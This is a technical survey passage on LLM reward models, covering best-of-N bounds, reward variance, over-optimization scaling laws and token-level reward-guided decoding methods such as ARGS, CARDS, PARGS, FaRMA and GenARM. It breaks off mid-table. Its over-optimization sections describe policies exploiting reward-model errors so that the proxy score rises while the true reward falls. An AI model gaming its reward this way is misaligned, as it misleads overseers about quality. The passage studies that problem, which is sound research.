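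A small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a high expected reward. Suppose the reward model gives the same top score to 1% of responses. Nine tenths of those have a true reward of V, and all other responses, including the remaining tenth, have a true reward of zero. The pairwise error is about 0.001 whatever V is. A method that picks evenly among the top-scoring responses loses V/10 on average compared with a policy that picks only those with reward V. That loss is 0.1 if V is 1 and 100 if V is 1,000. Sriraman and Block show that an opponent who knows the selection method can always construct such a case. A small squared error would rule it out, because the squared error grows as V moves away from the model's score.

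The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Best-of-N is close to optimal for winning comparisons when the reward model orders responses well, but it can be suboptimal for expected reward even when the model's numerical errors are small. If every response is either right or wrong, maximizing the win rate and maximizing expected reward are the same goal. Otherwise, the win rate suits casual chat better than medical advice, where one loss can matter more than many wins.

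A very large N can do harm even when the goal is win rate. Sriraman and Block propose picking at random from the top 1/M of the sampled responses. With M = 20 and N = 1,000, that means picking one of the 50 highest-scoring responses. This method still uses only the order of the scores, and its guarantee doesn't worsen as N grows.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

Besides proving that low reward variance slows training, Razin and colleagues tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. They trained five Bradley-Terry models on its preferences, using different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They also made a version of ArmoRM that kept its ranking but separated responses less. All scores were put on a common scale before the team measured their variance:

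| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with less separation | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with low variance raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the trained models worked better than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained models than under ArmoRM, and it could fall.

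After one pass, the correlation between a reward model's variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and overall accuracy correlated with the gain at 0.94. These figures come from only a few models, including one designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. In a second experiment, with existing reward models and several policies, the model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

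The variance of the scores also depends on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's likely responses and nearly equal scores to another's.

Training with squared error could also produce scores with low variance when labels are hard to predict, because the best predictions then stay close to the average label. Their variance equals the variance of the labels minus the remaining mean squared error, so if the labels have a variance of 1.6 and the error is 1.0, the scores have a variance of 0.6. Score gaps under the Bradley-Terry loss also shrink when annotators disagree, though overfitting can widen them again. Razin and colleagues trained all their own reward models on pairs, so their results don't show which loss gives more useful variance.

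### Over-optimization

Over-optimization happens when a policy's reward-model score keeps rising while the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022 by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs, 10% of which they held out for testing, and they trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gain in true reward closely followed

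best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants a and b to the results. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b). The divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so d, its square root, is 2.4 at N = 1,000 and 3.2 at N = 60,000. They chose the best-of-N formula from results up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more data gave higher true rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely improved on chance. Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the true reward achieved at a given KL divergence. It acted like stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

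Random errors alone can't explain the decline. If a score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, selecting for a higher score still raises the true reward, by an expected half of the gain in score. The true reward falls only if errors matter more among extreme responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward.

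More recent work adds the amount of preference data to the formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward:

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain divergence, only more data can raise this limit, and it does so very slowly. The theory implies that K should grow roughly with log M. For best-of-N, where K is about log N − 1, N should therefore grow as a power of M, with an exponent between 1/2 and 1.

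One experiment tested the role of data by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The trained models were then used to select from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the smallest model's results don't determine the exact form, but √(log M) fit the larger models better when the labels had no noise. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6.

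These experiments, like those of Gao and colleagues, trained every reward model with the pairwise loss, so they don't show whether squared error would lead to less over-optimization. The theory gives a partial answer. Its data limit assumes that labels reveal nothing about responses outside the dataset, and the proof would work equally well if annotators gave exact scores to the same responses. Under that assumption, scores can't raise the limit, though they might help a reward model get closer to it. But real reward models do generalize to new responses, and one loss could generalize better than the other.

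Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses is meant to correct errors that the policy exploits, but it can also reinforce them. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) calculate how each of the policy's responses will shift the reward model's weights at the next update. Ordinary training leaves this effect out, so the policy can keep producing overrated responses that then dominate the new training data. Their remedy penalizes the policy for influencing the reward model's updates this way, and it prevented the collapse in simulations and with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They develop the theory for losses on single responses, using squared error in their simulations, and extend it to the Bradley-Terry loss, so switching from one loss to the other would not by itself remove the feedback loop.

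## Guiding generation token by token with a trained reward model

Reward-guided decoding runs the reward model at every token, whereas best-of-N selection runs it only on finished responses. Most of the texts scored during reward-guided decoding therefore break off in the middle of a sentence, and the method's success depends on how well those scores predict the quality of the finished response.

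### One decoding step

A language model computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. At each step of reward-guided decoding, the decoding algorithm appends each of the k tokens with the highest logits to the current prefix, and the reward model scores each extended prefix. The algorithm multiplies each score by a weight β, adds the product to the token's logit, applies softmax to the k sums, and samples the next token.

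Suppose the prefix is "Boil it for", the only two candidates are "two" and "ten", and β is 2:

| Next token | Logit | Probability before | Reward | Logit + 2 × reward | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | 2.0 | 62% | 0.2 | 2.4 | 29% |
| ten | 1.5 | 38% | 0.9 | 3.3 | 71% |

The reward multiplies the odds of "ten" against "two" by exp(2 × 0.7) ≈ 4.1. If "ten" had not been among the k candidates, its probability would have been zero for any value of β.

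Adding 3 to both rewards raises the sums to 8.4 and 9.3, which are still 0.9 apart, so the probabilities stay the same. The added number can differ from prefix to prefix, because all the candidates at one step share a prefix. A Bradley-Terry model's free offset for each prompt therefore doesn't change the probabilities. But if a reward model scored finished texts systematically higher than unfinished ones, the end-of-text marker would become more likely whenever it was a candidate.

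Multiplying both rewards by 5 has the same effect as raising β from 2 to 10, which gives "ten" a probability of 99.8%. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the reward can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most e^β, or about 7.4 when β is 2. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed range, so the same β can have a weak effect with one reward model and an overwhelming effect with another.

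Even with bounded scores, the right β depends on how much the candidates' scores typically differ. Deng and Raffel used β values from 10 to 500 to reduce toxicity. At β = 100, a score difference of 0.01 between two candidates changes their relative odds by a factor of 2.7.

### Reward-augmented decoding

Deng and Raffel call this procedure reward-augmented decoding when the reward model is a causally masked network trained with the cumulative squared-error loss. That loss gives every training prefix a target, so the model has at least been trained on unfinished text.

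In the toxicity experiment, GPT-2 Small scored the candidates and GPT-2 Large wrote the text. The researchers sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt and rated them with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. They recorded the highest rating among the 25, and whether any rating exceeded 0.5. They measured fluency by perplexity under a larger model, GPT-2 XL, where a lower number means more predictable text. PPO and Quark, two methods that train the language model itself, provide a comparison:

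| Method | Mean highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.384 | 25.7% | 11.3 |
| k = 20, β = 10 | 0.265 | 7.6% | 12.5 |
| k = 20, β = 100 | 0.148 | 0.5% | 13.7 |
| k = 20, β = 300 | 0.099 | 0.1% | 20.0 |
| k = 50, β = 100 | 0.146 | 0.4% | 19.0 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |

With k = 20 candidate tokens and β = 100, toxicity fell by more than half and perplexity rose only slightly. Raising k to 50 barely reduced toxicity further and made the text much less fluent, because it allowed unlikely tokens. The comparison with PPO and Quark is approximate because their figures come from an earlier paper and Perspective API changes over time.

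In the sentiment experiment, the method steered GPT-2 Large towards positive text after prompts that the model otherwise always continued negatively. With k = 20 and β = 30, 43.9% of continuations were positive, about the same as with PPO (43.1%) and at a similar perplexity. With k = 50 and β = 60, the share rose to 63.6%, but perplexity rose from 16.7 to 39.2. The classifier that counted positive continuations was trained on movie reviews that were also in the reward model's training data, which may have helped the method. PPO and Quark had a more direct advantage because they used that same classifier as their training signal.

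The same small reward model also worked with LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, though less well. At β = 100, the mean highest toxicity for LLaMA 65B fell from 0.337 to 0.232, compared with 0.148 for GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel suspect this is because LLaMA and GPT-2 split text into tokens differently, so the reward model receives token sequences unlike those it trained on. They recommend using a small reward model from the same family as the language model.

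Steering multiplies the computation by a factor that depends on the relative size of the two models. A network with N parameters, not counting embeddings, needs about 2N arithmetic operations to process a token. For GPT-2 Small this comes to 0.17 billion, or 3.4 billion for 20 candidates. GPT-2 Large needs 1.42 billion operations to produce a token, so steering multiplies the total by 3.4. LLaMA 65B needs 129 billion, so the same steering multiplies the total by only 1.03. With 50 candidates, the factors would be about 7 and 1.07. These figures leave out the memory needed to store vectors for every candidate and the time spent copying them, which slows generation.

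### ARGS

In *ARGS*, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) used an ordinary RLHF reward model in nearly the same procedure. They trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on finished responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which crowd workers marked the more helpful and harmless of two replies. The model ranked 74.6% of held-out pairs correctly. They prefer this pairwise loss to Deng and Raffel's because it matches standard RLHF.

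ARGS adds w times the reward to the language model's output for each candidate, so w has the same role as β. The greedy version always picks the token with the highest sum ("ten" in the egg example), while the stochastic version samples.

With LLaMA-7B, ten candidates and w = 1.5, the greedy version raised the mean reward from 5.73 under unsteered greedy decoding to 6.87. The stochastic version reached 6.56 and repeated itself less. The paper reports the greedy version's gain as 19.56%, but a percentage of a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed meaning, because adding 5 to every score would reduce the gain to about 11% without changing the training loss. The difference of 1.14 is more informative, because under the Bradley-Terry model a response that scores 1.14 higher should win about 76% of comparisons.

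But the same reward model steered the text and graded it, so some of the measured gain may come from text that the model wrongly scores highly. GPT-4, which played no part in the steering, rated the ARGS response at least as good as the unsteered greedy one on 64.3% of 300 prompts. It rated ARGS at least as good as top-k sampling, which draws at random from the k most probable tokens, on 54.3%. Both percentages include ties, so GPT-4 preferred the top-k response on the other 45.7% of prompts.

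Raising w increased the mean reward up to a point, then decreased it. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a large w favors short-term gains. The procedure looks only one token ahead and picks a token that makes the current prefix score well, even if another would lead to a better finished response. One of their samples may be an example of this. When asked about winter gloves, the steered model recommended leather and then wrote seven consecutive sentences beginning with "They are also". Greedy decoding is prone to repetition even without a reward model, so the steering may not be the cause.

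With ten candidates, ARGS took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding on a 2.7-billion-parameter language model. Researchers still use ARGS as a baseline. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) sets w to 1.0 on HH-RLHF and 0.5 on four other benchmarks. Unbounded scores can require this kind of retuning.

### Why the scores of prefixes could be arbitrary

In 2024, Rashid and colleagues proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss only on finished responses may give an unfinished response any score. They express a response's score as the sum of its token rewards, so the score of an unfinished response is the sum up to that point. Training constrains only the total for the finished response, and infinitely many sets of token rewards have the same total.

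In the paper's example, every token has a reward of 0 except the last, which receives the whole score. The reward model ranks finished responses perfectly, but every prefix scores 0. After "Boil it for", "ten" and "two" both score 0, so their probabilities stay at 38% and 62% whatever the value of β. The reward model affects decoding only at the last token, after the answer has already recommended a boiling time. The theorem also allows a reward model to score "Boil it for two" above "Boil it for ten" and still rank the two finished answers correctly. Decoding with that model would be worse, because it would make the wrong answer more likely.

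The scores of prefixes are free because they don't appear in the loss, not because the loss is pairwise. A squared-error loss on the last token alone would also leave them free. For this theorem, the difference between Deng and Raffel's model and the one in ARGS is that Deng and Raffel's loss applies at every prefix.

The theorem describes what the loss allows when each prefix's score can take any value independently of the others. In a real network the scores are not independent, because the same weights score both prefixes and finished responses, and the two kinds of text can be very similar. For example, "Boil it for ten minutes" is a prefix of response A, but it would also be a complete short answer, so a network that has learned to score short answers will probably give this prefix a sensible score too. Experiments are needed to determine how far this generalization extends.

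### How ordinary reward models score prefixes in practice

Rashid and colleagues tested the scores directly on 40 pairs of summaries written by people. They cut a quarter of the pairs to 25% of their length, a quarter to 50% and a quarter to 75%, and left the rest whole. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model agreed with them on 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened pairs, respectively, and on 80% of the whole ones. Guessing would give 50% at any length. These figures are very rough because there were only about ten pairs at each length. They may also partly reflect how hard it is for people to tell which of two fragments will turn out better.

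ARGS should improve the finished text only if the scores of prefixes are useful. The same paper compares ARGS with unsteered top-k sampling and best-of-10 on three tasks. The table gives the mean reward of 100 responses and its standard error, according to a reward model for complete responses. The reward scales differ between tasks.

| Task | Top-k sampling | ARGS | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
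| Summaries of Reddit posts | −0.11 ± 0.28 | 1.57 ± 0.21 | 2.20 ± 0.19 |
| HH-RLHF dialogue | −1.42 ± 0.21 | −0.97 ± 0.19 | 0.17 ± 0.18 |
| UltraFeedback prompts | −0.18 ± 0.12 | 0.01 ± 0.12 | 1.15 ± 0.08 |

On summaries, ARGS gained 1.68, nearly five times the standard error of the difference. Some of this gain may come from greedy selection rather than the reward, because ARGS took the top token each time and the baseline sampled at random. But greedy selection is unlikely to explain most of it, since it accounted for less than a fifth of the advantage of ARGS over top-k sampling in Khanov and colleagues' experiment. The reward model's scores for unfinished summaries must therefore have contained useful information. On the other two tasks, the gains were less than twice the standard error, and best-of-10 did far better.

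A translation test made a fairer comparison by using unsteered greedy decoding as the baseline. ARGS lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4. Both figures have a margin of about 3.5, so this is only weak evidence that steering made the translations worse.

Other teams' results are also mixed. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that ARGS raised GPT-4's average rating of responses from 5.26 to 5.82 with LLaMA-7B and from 7.05 to 7.57 with Mistral-7B, slightly more than best-of-20 did. But *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found that with Llama-3.2-3B, every token-level method tested made responses both less helpful and less harmful than the unsteered model's. The prompts came from a safety dataset, and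 helpfulness was measured with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model. Best-of-N did best among the methods that leave the language model unchanged.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute ARGS's weakness to scoring prefixes with a reward model trained on full responses. This can't be the whole explanation, because a version with a reward model trained on prefixes also did poorly in their experiments. Together, the results suggest that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model often scores prefixes better than chance, but not reliably enough for decoding guided by it to match best-of-N.

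### Finishing the text before scoring it

A program can avoid scoring unfinished text by having the language model complete the response after each candidate token. The reward model scores the completed response, and the candidate's reward is that score or the mean score over several such completions, called rollouts. The theorem no longer applies, because the reward model scores only the kind of text it was trained on.

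Scoring candidate tokens with rollouts takes a great deal of computation. For a 128-token response, with ten candidates at each step and one rollout per candidate, the language model would write about 81,000 extra tokens and the reward model would score 1,280 responses. Best-of-20 requires 2,560 tokens and 20 scores. A single rollout also gives a noisy estimate, since an answer that begins well can still end badly by chance. Averaging over four rollouts would halve the typical error but quadruple the computation.

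### Scoring one segment at a time

Li, Wang and colleagues take a cheaper approach, called CARDS, which scores the text only at natural breaks. The language model writes until it becomes uncertain about the next token, as measured by the entropy of its probabilities:

H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. When H exceeds a threshold, the segment ends just before the uncertain token. In the egg example, a break might fall before the number, where "ten" and "two" are both likely. The next segment could then be "ten minutes" or "two minutes", and the reward model would score the text once the phrase is complete.

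The program always accepts a segment if the text so far scores at least τ. Otherwise, it accepts the segment with probability exp((r − τ)/b), where r is the score and b is a temperature. With b = 0.7, a text that scores 1 below τ has a 24% chance of being accepted. If the program rejects the segment, the language model writes another one from the same point. The threshold τ rises as the response grows because longer prefixes tend to score higher.

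They found that an ordinary reward model ranked partial responses more accurately when they ended at these breaks than when they ended after a fixed number of tokens, with accuracy close to that for full responses. The scores at the breaks also correlated more strongly with the scores of the finished responses. They conclude that the reward model's score at a break approximates the mean score of the language model's possible completions. Correlation is too weak to establish this. It would stay the same if all the partial scores were too low by a constant or only half as spread out, and some correlation is inevitable because the finished response contains the partial one.

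Unlike the token-level procedure, this method is sensitive to the reward model's offset, because it compares each score with a target instead of with the scores of other candidates. If a Bradley-Terry model scores all responses to one prompt 3 points lower, the program may repeatedly reject good segments. The starting value of τ depends partly on the score of the prompt alone, which may correct some of this, but the final target is the same for all prompts. Rejection sampling of whole responses has the same problem. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* uses a target of 12.0 with one current reward model, which would not be meaningful for another.

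Li, Wang and colleagues measured the cost with LLaMA-7B and a reward model of similar size. A call is one pass through a model, and TreeBoN is a method that combines best-of-N with tree search:

| Method | Language model calls per response | Reward model calls per response | Minutes per 100 responses | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 235 | 5.80 |
| ARGS | 128 | 5,120 | 239 | 5.82 |
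| TreeBoN | 856 | 45 | 96 | 6.05 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 76 | 6.28 |

CARDS took about a third as long as best-of-20 or ARGS, and GPT-4 rated its responses higher. However, the comparison puts ARGS at a disadvantage. Its 5,120 reward model calls imply 40 candidates per token, although Khanov and colleagues had found little difference between 10 and 40. Ten candidates would need only 1,280 calls.

A smaller reward model would further reduce the computation needed for token-level steering. Rashid and colleagues estimate that scoring ten candidates with a reward model about a twentieth the size of Llama-2-7B adds 47% to the computation needed for generation, while best-of-10 adds 900%. Their estimate counts the processing of only one new token per candidate. The true number of operations is higher because the reward model they used, DeBERTa, lacks causal masking and must reprocess the whole text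 for each candidate.

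## Training a reward model to score unfinished responses

Developers can try to improve a reward model's prefix scores by training it on prefixes. But people label finished responses, so a prefix's target has to come from responses that begin with it. Those responses can differ greatly in quality, and developers can reduce them to a single number in more than one way.

### What number a prefix should get

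In 2025, Rashid and colleagues illustrated the problem with two prefixes. After prefix A, the language model is equally likely to write an ending with a reward of 6 or one with a reward of −6. After prefix B, it always writes an ending with a reward of 4. B looks better by mean reward (4 versus 0), but A looks better by maximum reward (6 versus 4).

The KL-penalized objective leads to a third number. Its optimal policy, π_β, multiplies the probability of each finished response by exp(β × reward) and rescales. To find the probability of a prefix under π_β, Rashid and colleagues (2024) add up the probabilities of all the responses that begin with it. The result is the prefix's original probability times the mean of exp(β × reward) over the language model's endings, again rescaled. Token-by-token decoding therefore follows π_β exactly if it adds β times this score to each candidate's log-probability:

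soft value = (1/β) × log(mean of exp(β × reward))

As β shrinks towards zero, the soft value approaches the mean, and as β grows, it approaches the maximum. For prefix A it is 1.70 at β = 0.1 and 5.31 at β = 1, and it passes B's value of 4 when β is about 0.34. If the unsteered language model is equally likely to write either prefix, the three kinds of value give these results at β = 1:

| Value of a prefix | A | B | Probability of choosing A |
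|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 4 | 2% |
| Soft | 5.31 | 4 | 79% |
| Maximum | 6 | 4 | 88% |

The mean is low for A because it averages over the endings the language model would write without steering. But steering continues after A is chosen, so the decoder would almost always go on to the ending worth 6. The maximum treats A as if decoding will find the best ending, however improbable it is. If the language model wrote the ending worth 6 once in a million times and the ending worth −6 otherwise, A's maximum would still be 6, but its soft value at β = 1 would be about −5.8.

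Rashid and colleagues prefer the maximum. They argue that a prefix's value should not depend on the language model, because that is the model they want to improve. This is hard to reconcile with the KL-penalized objective, whose soft values weight each ending by its probability under the reference model. The maximum may also distinguish poorly between real prefixes, because almost any opening can still lead to a good response. For example, "Boil it for two" could continue "minutes and the yolk will be runny, so give it ten", which is nearly as good as an answer that recommends ten minutes from the start.

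Computing exact soft values would require summing over every possible ending, so practical methods learn either an approximation to one of these values or a different quantity.

### Giving each prefix the pair's label

PARGS, the method that Rashid and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the Bradley-Terry loss to prefixes. If an annotator preferred response y_w to y_l, PARGS treats the first i tokens of y_w as preferred to the first i tokens of y_l:

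L_i = −log σ(r(first i tokens of y_w) − r(first i tokens of y_l))

For the two egg answers, the loss has no effect at "Boil it for", because both responses share that prefix and their scores there are always equal. One token later, training raises the score of "Boil it for ten" above that of "Boil it for two", although nobody compared those fragments. The researchers concede that people would struggle to compare unfinished text.

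They prove that, with unlimited data, the gap between two prefixes' scores equals the log-odds that a response beginning with the first beats a response beginning with the second. A prefix's PARGS score therefore reflects how often responses beginning with it won in the preference data. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data contain A's two endings equally often, the ending worth 6 beats B's ending 88% of the time and the ending worth −6 almost never does. A then wins 44% of comparisons and should score 0.24 below B.

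The proof assumes that one score per prefix can reproduce all these win rates, which is not always possible. For example, if all the endings of a prefix C have a reward of 0, A beats C half the time, so A and C should have equal scores, while B should score 4 above C. B would then have to score both 4 and 0.24 above A. The learned scores are therefore a compromise that depends on how often each comparison occurs, even though the finished responses in this example fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

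In their 2025 paper, Rashid and colleagues give a counterexample to PARGS, their earlier method. A version for the egg question has three comparisons in the training data. The best answer begins "Boil it for ten minutes" and beats an answer that begins "Boil it for twelve minutes". The twelve-minute answer beats "Boil it for ten hours" and "Boil it for ten seconds". The opening "Boil it for ten" has won only one of its three comparisons with "Boil it for twelve", so PARGS scores it lower by log 2 ≈ 0.69, although it leads to the best answer. Decoding with these scores would discourage a language model from writing "ten", even if the model never writes "ten hours". The cumulative squared-error loss of 2023 has a similar weakness, because it also averages over the endings in the training data.

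### Scoring every next token in one call

The same paper introduces FaRMA, which changes both the output layer and the loss. Like a language model, the network outputs one number for each token in the vocabulary, so a single call scores every candidate. Training alternates between the Bradley-Terry loss on finished responses and a constraint on prefixes:

½ × (V(prefix) − max V(prefix + next token))²

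V is the model's score, and the maximum runs over all next tokens. FaRMA learns people's preferences through the pairwise loss and uses a squared error to carry their effect back to earlier tokens. If the constraint holds everywhere, "Boil it for" has the same score as it would with the best next word added, and so on up to the best finished answer. Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, uses the same kind of target. An ordinary reward model would need a separate call for each token in the vocabulary to compute the maximum.

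With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, no prefix scores higher than one that leads to the best response, though ties are possible. In practice, training applies the constraint only to prefixes of preferred responses, and the maximum includes many tokens that never followed those prefixes in the data. Taking a maximum also favors overestimates. If the scores of 50,257 equally good tokens had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score would typically be more than four standard deviations too high. An overestimate can affect decoding only if it differs among the candidates at a given step.

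FaRMA's speed comes from its output layer. In a summarization test, it generated 100 summaries in 5 minutes, while ARGS, PARGS and controlled decoding (a squared-error method), which each called the reward model ten times per token, took 29 to 32 minutes. A model trained with squared error could have the same kind of output layer, and Troshin and colleagues built a fast design of this kind.

### Adding up token log-probabilities

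Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, make the score of a response a sum over its tokens:

r(x, y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here π_r is a network with the architecture of a language model, and y_<t is the text before token t. If π_r gives "ten" a probability of 0.8 and "two" 0.1 after "Boil it for", and the remaining tokens contribute equally to both responses, response A scores log 8 ≈ 2.08 above response B. Training multiplies these sums by a constant and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to them. This is the direct preference optimization loss without the reference model. During decoding, the program multiplies the language model's probability for each possible next token by π_r's probability raised to a chosen power, so generating each token takes only one call to each model.

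The pairwise loss still applies only to finished responses. An ordinary reward model can therefore give prefixes arbitrary scores, but this format prevents that by requiring the probabilities after every prefix to sum to one. Xu and colleagues prove that, for any reward function, exactly one score of this form differs from it only by an offset that depends only on the prompt. The rewards of all finished responses therefore determine the score of every prefix. Apart from the offset, that score is the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over the prefix's possible endings.

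This closely resembles the soft value, except that it weights all endings equally instead of by their probability under the language model. If the three endings in the example were the only ones possible, GenARM would choose A 88% of the time at β = 1, compared with 79% under π_β. Xu and colleagues show that their scores can represent any π_β as a distribution over whole responses, but sampling one token at a time and rescaling at each step doesn't reproduce that distribution exactly.

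In a test with LLaMA-7B on 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's response to that of ARGS on 65% of prompts and the ARGS response on 26%. Both methods used 7-billion-parameter reward models trained on HH-RLHF with the pairwise loss, so the format of the score probably explains much of the difference. Against a model trained with direct preference optimization, GenARM won 48% of comparisons and lost 45%.

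Generating a 128-token response took 7.3 seconds with GenARM, 7.7 with ARGS and 87 with CARDS, which scores one segment at a time. Li and colleagues had found CARDS to be three times faster than ARGS, so such timings depend heavily on implementation and settings.

In another test, with longer answers and language models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, ARGS produced gibberish at its usual reward weight of 1.5, and Xu and colleagues had to reduce the weight to 0.4. GenARM beat best-of-16 in direct comparisons at all three sizes, but best-of-16 had the higher length-adjusted win rate when both methods were compared with GPT-4's answers. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) extend GenARM's form of score to several objectives at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

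### Fitting the language model's own continuations

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a network to predict a prefix's mean value, meaning the average reward if the frozen language model finishes the response. They do this with squared error in two ways. The simpler one, CD-FUDGE, samples responses from the language model, has a reward model score each of them, and uses that score as the target for every prefix:

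½ × Σ_t (V(first t tokens) − r(x, y))²

The formula resembles the 2023 cumulative loss without the weights. Short texts therefore don't count more than long ones at a shared prefix, and the score that minimizes the loss is an unweighted mean. More importantly, the mean is over the endings this language model would write.

A single ending gives a noisy target. The other method, CD-Q, uses as its target the average of the network's own predictions for each possible next token, weighted by the language model's probabilities. If "Boil it for" can continue with "ten", which has a probability of 0.38 and a predicted value of 0.9, or "two", which has a probability of 0.62 and a predicted value of 0.2, the target for "Boil it for" is about 0.47. FaRMA's constraint would use the maximum, 0.9. CD-Q can train on text from any source, but it needs the language model's probabilities at every step. In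 a test where the reward was the length of the response, CD-Q's predictions were much less noisy than CD-FUDGE's.

Mean values are correct for a different objective, which weighs reward against KL divergence for the next token only and assumes that the language model writes the rest of the response unaided. Mudgal and colleagues note that this objective is more restrictive than the RLHF objective, which covers whole responses.

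The experiments used a small model, PaLM 2-XXS. Steering token by token improved helpfulness and harmlessness barely more than the other methods did. Sampling several blocks of tokens and keeping the one with the highest prefix score worked better, but still fell short of best-of-N. When the reward was length, choosing among 6 blocks at a time did about as well as choosing among 50 complete responses. Length can be measured exactly, so the weaker results on helpfulness may be due to noisier labels. The pairwise reward model that supplied those labels ranked 71% of held-out pairs correctly, and the two squared-error models trained on its scores each ranked 63% correctly.

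### One target per prefix or one per response

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, compare two squared-error losses. For a response of T tokens with label R, they are

per-token: (1/T) × Σ_t (V_t − R)²

aggregate: ((1/T) × Σ_t V_t − R)²

The per-token loss compares each V_t, the score after t tokens, with the label, while the aggregate loss compares only the average of these scores with the label. For a three-token response with a label of 1, scores of 1, 1 and 1 give both losses their minimum of zero. Scores of 3, 0 and 0, or of −5, 2 and 6, also make the aggregate loss zero, but not the per-token loss.

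The aggregate loss therefore does not determine the scores of individual prefixes, much as the pairwise loss on finished responses does not. The unfinished prefixes can have any scores, as long as the score at the last token makes the average correct. This would be true even with labels for every possible response, because each response has its own last score to adjust. The aggregate loss does not even determine the score of the finished response, although a squared-error loss at the last token would.

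Training may still produce useful scores. The derivative of the aggregate loss with respect to each prefix's score is the same throughout a response, 2/T times the difference between the average score and the label. The loss therefore pushes all the scores in a response up equally when their average is below the label, and down equally when it is above. Since the network shares weights across texts, wording that occurs mostly in good responses should end up with higher scores than wording that occurs mostly in bad ones.

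Hu and colleagues object that the per-token loss gives every prefix of a response the same label, although the value of a prefix should be an average over possible endings. The loss averages the labels of responses that share a prefix, but most long prefixes occur in only one response, so the network can learn to repeat that response's label. In their tests, the per-token model's scores varied for the first few tokens and then stayed nearly constant, while the aggregate model's scores kept changing.

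To find out whether these changes were noise, they inserted bad passages into responses and compared the scores inside each passage with those outside it, measuring the difference in standard deviations of the outside scores. When the phrase "Banana elephant purple" was in the middle of a response, the aggregate model's scores were 3.0 to 4.8 standard deviations lower inside the phrase than outside it, and the per-token model's were 1.3 to 1.6 lower. The aggregate model also responded more strongly to fluent filler and repeated sentences.

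These results show that the aggregate scores contain information about local quality, but not that they are better estimates of a prefix's value. Nonsense in the middle of an answer permanently lowers the expected final reward, so an ideal prefix score would drop at the nonsense phrase and stay low. If the drop came halfway through the response and the score were otherwise constant, the measured difference would be exactly −1. The per-token model comes closer to this ideal than the aggregate model, whose scores seem to measure what each passage contributes.

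The aggregate model nevertheless steered better. Hu and colleagues tested both on 100 prompts from each of two sets, HEx-PHI (harmful requests) and AlpacaEval (ordinary instructions). A reward model that had not taken part in training or steering gave these mean scores:

| Language model and prompts | No steering | ARGS | Per-token loss | Aggregate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
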